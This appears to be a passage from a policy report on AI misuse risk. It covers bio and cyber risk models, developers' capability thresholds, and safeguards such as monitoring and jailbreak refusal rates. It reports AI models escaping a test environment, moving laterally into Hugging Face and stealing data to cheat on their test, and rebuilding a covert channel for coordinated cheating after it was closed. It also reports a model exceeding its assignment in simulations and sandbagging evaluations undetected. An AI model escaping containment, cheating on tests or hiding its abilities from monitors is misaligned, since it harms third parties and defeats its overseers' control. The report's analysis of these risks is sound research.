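The NCSC expects the use of such malware to grow. *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, in The Straits Times, reports that the agency considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the expected rise in incidents to old weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale. If Horne is right, the ability to find vulnerable systems may matter more than the malware itself.

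### Models that left their assignment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company wanting them to, unlike in the earlier cases, where a person set out to do harm with a model. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment. According to its preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models used a previously unknown weakness to get out, gained greater privileges, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

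The models thus completed a whole operation against a real company, from finding a way in to taking what they were after. No malicious expert filled in missing steps, so in this respect the breach is stronger evidence than the espionage campaign of what models can do alone. But the models had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, since they were running on the developer's own computers and their task was already to find and exploit weaknesses.

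CSIS cites a timeline in which warning signs appeared weeks before the breach. Models in training had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and had used shared systems to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, repaired the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the breach. If this timeline is right, the models could recover as a group from a defender's countermeasure, an ability that a cyber range without defenders doesn't test.

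Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that AISI has since measured how often the model exceeds its assignment in simulation. When the instructions did not say whether the model could use the internet, it pursued simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clear limits greatly reduced the behavior, but someone has to think of them in advance, and even a 0.4% rate can produce many incidents if a company runs thousands of agents.

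Misuse and unauthorised action need different safeguards. A developer can refuse a malicious customer's requests or close the account, but neither measure would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which involved no malicious customer. In that case, the developer needed stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a readiness to stop when agents misbehaved. Both risks, however, grow as models get better at linking the stages of an attack.

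### Why biology has no comparable result

These tests and incidents show that a model can now sometimes combine its cyber skills to carry out a whole operation. The range tests took place under known conditions but without human defenders, while the incidents involved real targets but rarely came with a count of the failures. The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to dismiss the range results as an artefact of simulation.

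No biological trial has shown the same for a weapon. Active Site tested separate tasks, and Sequitur connected the steps only in simulation. The gap in the evidence is partly deliberate, since a full test would be too dangerous. The lack of a positive result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed attempt in an end-to-end test would be.

The cyber results have some bearing on biology. Zero Energy undermines the once reasonable expectation that a model would lose track of any long project or get stuck on its first serious mistake. This applies to work a model can do on a computer, which includes planning an experiment and analysing its data. Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could get a novice through the physical steps.

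## Turning test results into estimates of risk

Even a model that could guide a novice through the physical steps of making a bioweapon would do no harm unless someone wanted to use it for that. Almost any adult could start a forest fire with a box of matches, yet very few do. To get from ability to risk, an assessor also has to estimate how many people could act, how many of them would want to, how often something would stop them and how bad the result would be.

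These other quantities can matter more than the test result. Suppose a model doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 5% to 10%. If ten people try each year, the expected number of successes rises from one every two years to one a year. If one person tries every hundred years, it rises from one every 2,000 years to one every 1,000.

### Six numbers for a lone attacker

Righetti estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies six numbers:

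- A, actors: people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment, at roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
- L, laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference.
- O, operational success: the share of those people who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police.
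- R, radicalization: the share who would put at least a month's work into such a weapon in a given year.
- E, escalation: the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- D, damage: the number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and multiplying by D gives expected deaths per year. (The report's summary tables label O as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the body of the report defines it as a success rate, which fits the calculations.)

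The evidence for these numbers varies a lot in quality. Degree statistics give a fair idea of A, and data from natural pandemics give a fair idea of D. Estimates of L rely mostly on expert opinion and must account for people giving up. Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves each time the effort required doubles, so of those willing to spend a month, 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. A model that helped only after a year of practice would therefore help few of them.

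R is even harder to estimate. Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with past attempts to get biological weapons, attempts to assassinate US presidents and other rare violence, and got figures of about 0.01 to 0.1 attempts per million people per year. Official records may also miss many cases. They show about 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people actually had such intentions.

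### One group through the calculation

Righetti runs the calculation separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

Without AI help, 1% of the 20 million STEM graduates (200,000 people) could make the virus, and 26% of those (52,000) would also succeed operationally. At a radicalization rate of 0.03 per million per year, that group would produce a capable attacker about once in 640 years. With a 20% chance that an attack escalates into an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.03%.

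Now suppose that AI models can give both laboratory and operational coaching. Righetti defines this by two hypothetical test results. In a three-month laboratory trial, models would raise the share of STEM graduates who can make the virus by ten percentage points, and a panel of judges would find the attack plans that graduates wrote with a model's help satisfactory. L then rises from 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubles R, because people who know that a model would help may be more willing to try. The same multiplication gives 572,000 capable people and a yearly probability of about 0.69%.

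The other two groups work the same way, with smaller numbers of capable people or lower rates of intent.

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | With both kinds of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Sum of the rounded figures | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Righetti's published result | 0.15% | 1.05% |

Righetti gives a 90% range for the probability of 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to about 13% with coaching. With coaching, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If models also helped identify more dangerous viruses, the probability would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 because each epidemic would kill more people.

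Multiplying the rounded entries does not give exactly the published totals. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, but the published total is 2,000. The totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each parameter from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each published total summarizes all the results, and when the ranges are lopsided, it can differ considerably from the product of the typical values.

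The estimate also depends on whether it uses the median or the average. The 2,000 deaths are the median of the simulated results, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities with a long upper tail often do, the published range implies an average of roughly 8,000. A government weighing costs against benefits would normally want the average, because it accounts for the rare results with enormous death tolls.

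### What drives the increase

The elevenfold rise in the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, a very large group, contributes most to the increase. Changing L alone, for all three groups, raises the sum in the table from 0.16% to 0.69%. Doubling R for the two less expert groups then raises it to 1.14%, so nearly half of the total increase depends on a guess about how opportunity affects intent.

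The table keeps O at 26% even with the model's operational coaching, because Righetti assumes that the coaching roughly offsets a drop in the average ability of the people who reach the operational stage. The few graduates who can make a virus today are probably unusually capable, so they should also be better than average at the operational stage. If a model let many more people through the laboratory stage, the newcomers would be less capable.

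Changing one parameter has a limited effect because the others still constrain expected deaths. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if STEM graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their radicalization rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

In the coaching scenario, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline in the table, and Righetti assumes that AI only doubles their laboratory success.

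### Putting the laboratory trial into the model

Righetti published these estimates before Active Site reported the results of its laboratory trial. In that trial, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without them, so there was no ten-point gain. Taken at face value, this result implies that L should not rise and the risk stays at the baseline.

It is fairer to use the trial's estimate that models made success at the core sequence 1.32 times as likely. If L rises by that factor for STEM graduates and others, and R stays the same, the sum in the table rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.35 times, the sum is still only 0.22%. Mid-2025 models therefore seem to have been far from the coaching scenario, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn.

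The trial's absolute success rate is probably much too high to use for the complete process, because the trial's tasks were simplified and separate. Of the people with only the internet, 6.6% completed the core tasks, whereas Righetti expected 1% of STEM graduates to complete the whole process. Replacing that 1% with 6.6% in the model would double the baseline, to about 0.34%, without any contribution from AI.

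The trial provides no evidence about biologists with doctorates. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, the total would rise by 0.12 percentage points, about nine times the increase from applying the 1.32 estimate to everyone else. In this model, the lack of laboratory trials with experts therefore matters more than the uncertainty about novices.

### What the reviewers thought

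Six subject experts and five superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) reviewed a draft and entered their own estimates. With both kinds of coaching, their median estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Both estimates with coaching are lower than Righetti's, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in everyone's estimates.

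The reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. A separate survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's work, gave about 0.3% and about 2% on similar questions. Righetti suggests that these figures are higher partly because the survey's baseline may include epidemics from laboratory accidents.

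Reviewers differed much more than one would guess from the medians, and for some parameters their 90% ranges did not overlap. One wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor." Others thought AI might have a stronger effect than Righetti assumed. Several declined to raise R in the coaching scenario because they considered it too speculative.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

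There is more data for estimating cyber risk, because attacks are common and victims often report their losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, covering threats from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

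Small increases in every factor multiply. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07), although none of these increases would look alarming by itself.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the researchers divide it into the tactics listed in MITRE ATT&CK and multiply the chances of completing each one. They leave out any tactic whose failure would not end the attack. Experts estimate each chance on the assumption that the previous tactic succeeded, so the multiplication allows for tactics that depend on each other.

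The hardest part is deciding what a test score means for these factors. An earlier study by some of the same people, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step, developing and deploying malware, in a six-step attack on a large company. It split the probability of success at that step into the chance that attackers have access to the necessary capabilities and the chance that they succeed if they have that access. The nine later risk models assume full access, so they estimate the risk from an AI model whose safeguards have failed or that anyone can download and modify.

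Murray and colleagues carried out the full mapping with human experts for one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small businesses by moderately capable criminals. They first used incident data and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They then matched each factor to one of two benchmarks. They used Cybench, the set of 40 competition problems, for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For factors that involve exploiting working systems, they used BountyBench, which contains 40 real weaknesses that companies had paid people to find.

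The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They measured the difficulty of Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken. They asked nine security experts to estimate each factor, supposing that attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second, final round of estimates.

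Suppose attackers without AI get into a network 30% of the time (the numbers here are invented). An expert might raise this to 33% for attackers using a model that can solve only the easiest of the five tasks, and to 50% for a model that can solve the hardest. Someone who tests a new model can then look up the figure for the hardest task it solved, without consulting the experts again. A simulation combines the factors in the risk estimate, using one expert's answers at a time so that an optimist's low estimates are not mixed with other experts' higher ones.

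In seven of the nine risk models, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 were expected to cause more damage than attackers without it, and the estimates rose further for an AI model that could solve every benchmark task. All four factors contributed to the increase. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues describe the figures as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

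That warning is justified, since most of the estimates came from an AI. To cover thousands of parameters, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as Claude's.

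The instructions may have contributed to this caution. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes a prompt that tells the AI it has been overconfident in the past. The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

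### Objections to the numbers

Nobody can check an estimate of a very rare event's probability in a reasonable time. If the yearly probability of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of a decade without one is 98.5%. If the yearly probability is 1%, the chance is still 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore hardly help anyone choose between Righetti's two scenarios.

Another problem is that the steps depend on each other. Righetti tried to account for the link between laboratory success and operational success (O) by estimating O only for people who could already make the virus, but one reviewer found the two too closely linked to separate. The corrected rate for novices is also inconsistent, at 50% in the report's text and 26% in its tables. Using 50% in the tables would by itself nearly double the STEM graduates' share of the risk.

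Attackers' intent also changes with opportunity. Righetti's doubling of R is a guess at the size of this effect, which could be much larger or close to zero. A potential attacker might choose a biological weapon because a model makes it feasible, or stay with explosives because they are still easier. The cyber models partly allow for such changes, because the experts estimated the number of attackers separately for each level of AI ability. Defenders adapt too, so a mapping fixed in 2025 may not describe networks that have since changed.

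Finally, exact figures can look better supported than they are. The estimate of 981,000, for example, has a range of about 200,000 to almost 5 million. The uncertainty also grows as the calculation goes on. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. A developer who wanted to release a model, or a campaigner who wanted to stop it, could choose a figure within those ranges to support their case.

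### Why put numbers on it anyway

Anyone who calls a risk low or unacceptable has assumed something about intent and success, even without giving numbers. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call an attack "unlikely" may have in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold without realizing it.

In Righetti's model, a reviewer who accepts everything except the doubling of intent gets 0.69% instead of 1.14%, using the rounded figures, so that dispute changes the answer by less than a factor of two. A reviewer who thinks models cannot teach laboratory work disagrees about L, and the answer falls almost to the baseline. The second disagreement matters more, and a laboratory trial can help settle it. More trials would do little to narrow the range for R, but government agencies with private records of foiled plots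 might be able to.

The comparison between scenarios is also more certain than either probability, because much of the uncertainty applies equally to both. For example, if E, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, is 10% instead of 20%, both probabilities halve and the increase from coaching is still sevenfold. The overlap between the published ranges for the two scenarios therefore doesn't imply that coaching might make no difference.

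Analysts could check the cyber models' estimates, unlike the biological model's, against a few years of incident reports, because criminals attack small businesses with ransomware often enough for the reports to show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Analysts would still have to work out how much of any change was due to AI.

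## How developers decide that a model's misuse potential is significant

A developer has to decide within weeks whether to release a model and with what restrictions, long before incident reports could confirm a risk estimate. Most leading developers have therefore published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A useful threshold specifies who the model would help, what they could do with that help, and what they could do without it.

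### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. Models that reach either level need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. The definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI still used them in September 2026.

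Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic's reports on individual models call these CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 2026) has one Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and another for cyberattacks.

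| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help from the model | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new one | Not stated |
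| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Developing working exploits of all severity levels for unknown weaknesses in many hardened critical systems; or devising and carrying out new kinds of whole attack on hardened targets | Not stated |
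| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, with significant help from the model | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new agent, from start to finish, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
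| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" from high-impact attacks | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's High level in biology is about creating a threat, while CB-1 also requires deploying it. A model that helped with the laboratory work but not with release might therefore reach High but not CB-1. A model can reach either of OpenAI's cyber levels by excelling at one hard part of an attack or by carrying out a whole one. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

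Anthropic describes CB-2 in unusual detail. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, but it lacks a specialist of a kind that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world could replace. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google DeepMind instead defines its levels by expected harm, which depends on both what the model can do and how many people try to cause harm. It also has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

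Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, sets a red line for intolerable risk and a lower yellow line as an early warning. Assessors consider the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would enable the harm. In July 2025, the laboratory reported that none of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but it couldn't rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry.

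### The choice of comparison

The baselines in the table are fixed in the past, which matters more with each new model. Suppose each of five successive models makes success at some task 1.3 times as likely as the model before did. A tester who compares each model only with its predecessor finds a modest gain every time, even though the fifth model makes success 3.7 times as likely as it was at the original baseline.

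NIST's draft guidelines emphasise marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what malicious people could already do with other tools. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. But if every developer reasons this way, each may truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing.

Google DeepMind uses both comparisons. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider equally capable rival models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The company also promises to say when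 its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

### Proof, rule-out and precaution

Test results rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so much depends on what the developer does when it is unsure. It can wait for proof that the model has the ability before adding safeguards. It can look for evidence that the model lacks something the harm requires, and leave safeguards off if it finds such evidence. Or it can add safeguards as a precaution because it can't rule the ability out.

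A developer that waits for proof of significant misuse potential avoids restricting users unnecessarily, but may act too late. Testers can fail to bring out an ability that users later discover, and nobody can responsibly demonstrate a complete biological attack.

Ruling out a model's ability works well for compound tasks because showing that the model cannot do one necessary part can be enough. This reasoning fails if the part was not necessary, if the user or another tool can supply it, or if the model hid its ability to do it. OpenAI has found the last possibility hard to exclude. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, though only when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors.

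Precaution makes a developer less likely to miss a danger, but it burdens legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Precaution can also make a threshold less useful, because every new model gets the same label if the developer can't rule out the dangerous ability in any of them.

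The best approach depends on how bad it is to miss a real danger compared with adding safeguards needlessly. If safeguards fully prevent the harm, a developer should wait until it is 90% sure the model has the ability only if adding them needlessly is nine times as bad as missing a real danger. A developer who adds them at 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and one who adds them at 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the lower thresholds are much easier to defend. Imperfect safeguards prevent less harm for the same burden, so to justify them a developer would need to be somewhat surer that the model has the ability.

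### Decisions in biology

Anthropic took the precautionary approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Since October 2024, it had required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and it said it could no longer clearly make that case. The 2.53-fold gain in its planning trial was only about half its stated level of concern, which a developer waiting for proof could have treated as a pass. Anthropic released the model with what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include tighter security and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

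The participants only wrote plans, so the trial provided evidence about just part of the pathway. Outsiders could compare the two published ratios, but they couldn't check the grading without the plans, which Anthropic could hardly publish.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser, run code and draw on outside data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same label for that model's reasoning version. In June 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High, wording that doesn't make clear whether the company thinks they have the ability or just can't rule it out.

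These precautions may have been unnecessary against novices. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models of the same generation gave novices no clear advantage. But the results came long after the releases, so the developers had to decide without them, and the burden of the safeguards was much smaller than the harm a serious mistake would have caused.

By 2026, Anthropic had become more definite about known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, records that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. This evidence is indirect, because CB-1 is about people with basic training, who may be unable to follow advice that saves an expert time.

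In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic training. To rule out CB-2, Anthropic needs reason to think that the model can't replace a world-leading specialist at some stage between the design of a new agent and its deployment. In Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists, a model improved their plans but none was fully workable, which shows how a model can help experts without reaching CB-2.

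Outsiders can only partly check such a judgement. Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it must have a risk report reviewed externally only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A judgement about CB-2 doesn't trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

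OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High in biology, below Critical, in November 2026. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a new threat or by completing the engineering work without human intervention. Two of the tests bear directly on these criteria, but neither is conclusive. The pandemic specialists quoted by Turner found the model weak at helping develop new threats, but they were imitating a novice, not an expert. Sequitur's simulation came close to testing whether the model could do the engineering work alone, but its result can't decide the question without an agreed threshold. The specialists' detailed findings also have to stay secret, so outsiders have little more than their verdict to judge by.

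### Decisions in cyber

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. This too was a precaution, and OpenAI did not claim that the model had definitely reached the threshold. Such a label is hard for outsiders to refute because no particular test result has to support it. A month later, OpenAI extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model, as described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

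In June, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for its GPT-5.6 models. The decisive evidence, reported in *GPT-5.6*, was that the models failed to combine the parts of an attack into a complete attack on hardened targets.

In July, OpenAI's models did combine them when they breached Hugging Face. The breach showed a weakness in tying safeguards to release, because it happened in an internal test and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. It doesn't prove that the June decision was wrong, because it involved an unreleased model and nobody has established that Hugging Face counted as a hardened target.

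OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had determined that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out such capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

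High scores on exploit puzzles contributed to that conclusion, but the expert-led tests are stronger evidence. OpenAI says Astra found unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These are long and difficult parts of an attack, though an intruder would still have to choose a victim, stay hidden and do something harmful. Astra didn't need to carry out a whole attack to qualify as Critical, because OpenAI's definition lets a model qualify through exploits alone.

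However, the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples come mainly from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have tested more, but outsiders can't tell. The results from Irregular and AISI partly confirm the verdict, but Irregular saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets. The case for Critical is therefore stronger for exploits than for whole attacks.

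### Matching safeguards to stages

Splitting the task into stages also helps show where safeguards would do most good. Some of the best places are outside the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This screening makes materials harder to acquire, which can offset help that a model gives at other stages. By the product rule, if a model doubles the chance of success at the laboratory stage and screening halves the chance of getting the materials, the overall chance stays the same. Screening doesn't affect people who already have what they need, such as some laboratory insiders. If 40% of potential attackers were in that position, screening that stopped 90% of the others would prevent 54% of attempts. Checks against lists of known sequences also suit CB-1 better than CB-2, which is about new agents.

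Vetted access limits the model's help to people the developer has checked. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, with access for defenders to come later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach suits stages where honest and malicious requests look alike, such as finding a weakness in a program, because the developer can still judge who is asking. Its effect depends on how well the developer checks people and on whether anyone else gets into their accounts.

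Monitoring can cover several stages of a task at once. A user may ask separately for a summary of a company's systems, a way past a login page and a program that copies files, and only the combination looks like an attack. OpenAI says that Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

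Because a compound task needs many pieces of help, even imperfect refusals can stop it. OpenAI reports that in a test with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate forbidden answers and can try ten times for each. If all tries were independent, the attacker would get all ten answers 95% of the time from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.5% of the time from Astra. In practice, a trick that works once often works again, so the real difference is probably much smaller. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who needs only one forbidden answer would get it from Astra 59% of the time.

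Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without monitoring and train it not to refuse, so all of the safeguards inside the model fail together. Google DeepMind therefore recommends extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models that reach its CBRN or cyber level. It does not recommend the most expensive security in either case. It reasons that the people who gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and that defenders can partly adapt to cyberattacks.

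### Vague, self-judged and movable

Critics complain that words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" give developers too much discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. It raises particular concerns about the cyber thresholds. The word "hardened" also leaves too much discretion, as the contrast between AISI's and Irregular's results showed.

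Anthropic replies that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or prove too strict, and that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind also concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. These are fair reasons to change the tests, which soon become too easy for newer models, but weaker reasons to leave the actor or the baseline unspecified, because a company can keep those fixed while it replaces every test.

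Developers also assess their own models. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute in Boston, praises OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra that were against the company's interest, but points out that OpenAI set the threshold, built the scale and did the assessment itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds that the framework has improved but still depends on internal judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, though at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report and staff can anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

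ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements of November 2026 that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire more access to OpenAI's internal models, data and staff. Their first assessments examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. They don't cover whether a model has reached a biological or cyber misuse threshold, so OpenAI still decides that itself.

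The most serious criticism is that developers can move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered models that help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that gave such a team a lot of help without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, though it wrote in its change log that the change "revises" the threshold to fit the threat better.

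Developers can also change the safeguards that a threshold requires. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That reasoning is plausible, but the timing made the change look suspicious.

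Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The argument has some force, but every developer can use it, and it makes a threshold less binding as competition increases.

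Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn that a model may soon reach one. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move that threshold. OpenAI is changing its thresholds more openly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that partly date back to 2023.

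Developers have to revise some definitions because the early ones were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic publishes dated versions and change logs, which at least let outsiders see what has changed. A developer could remove much of the remaining suspicion by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

Common thresholds would make it harder for one company to change its own. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. But the proposal concerns a system's general intelligence, which OpenAI would measure partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity doesn't show who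 could use the model to complete an attack, so developers would still need separate thresholds for misuse.

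## How the two examples are presented to the public

Few legislators or newspaper readers read developers' safety frameworks. Most people learn about AI misuse from testimony, laws, company announcements and headlines, which have to summarize a long series of steps in a sentence or two. Some of these texts still mention the separate steps, while others reduce them to a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

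### What company leaders said

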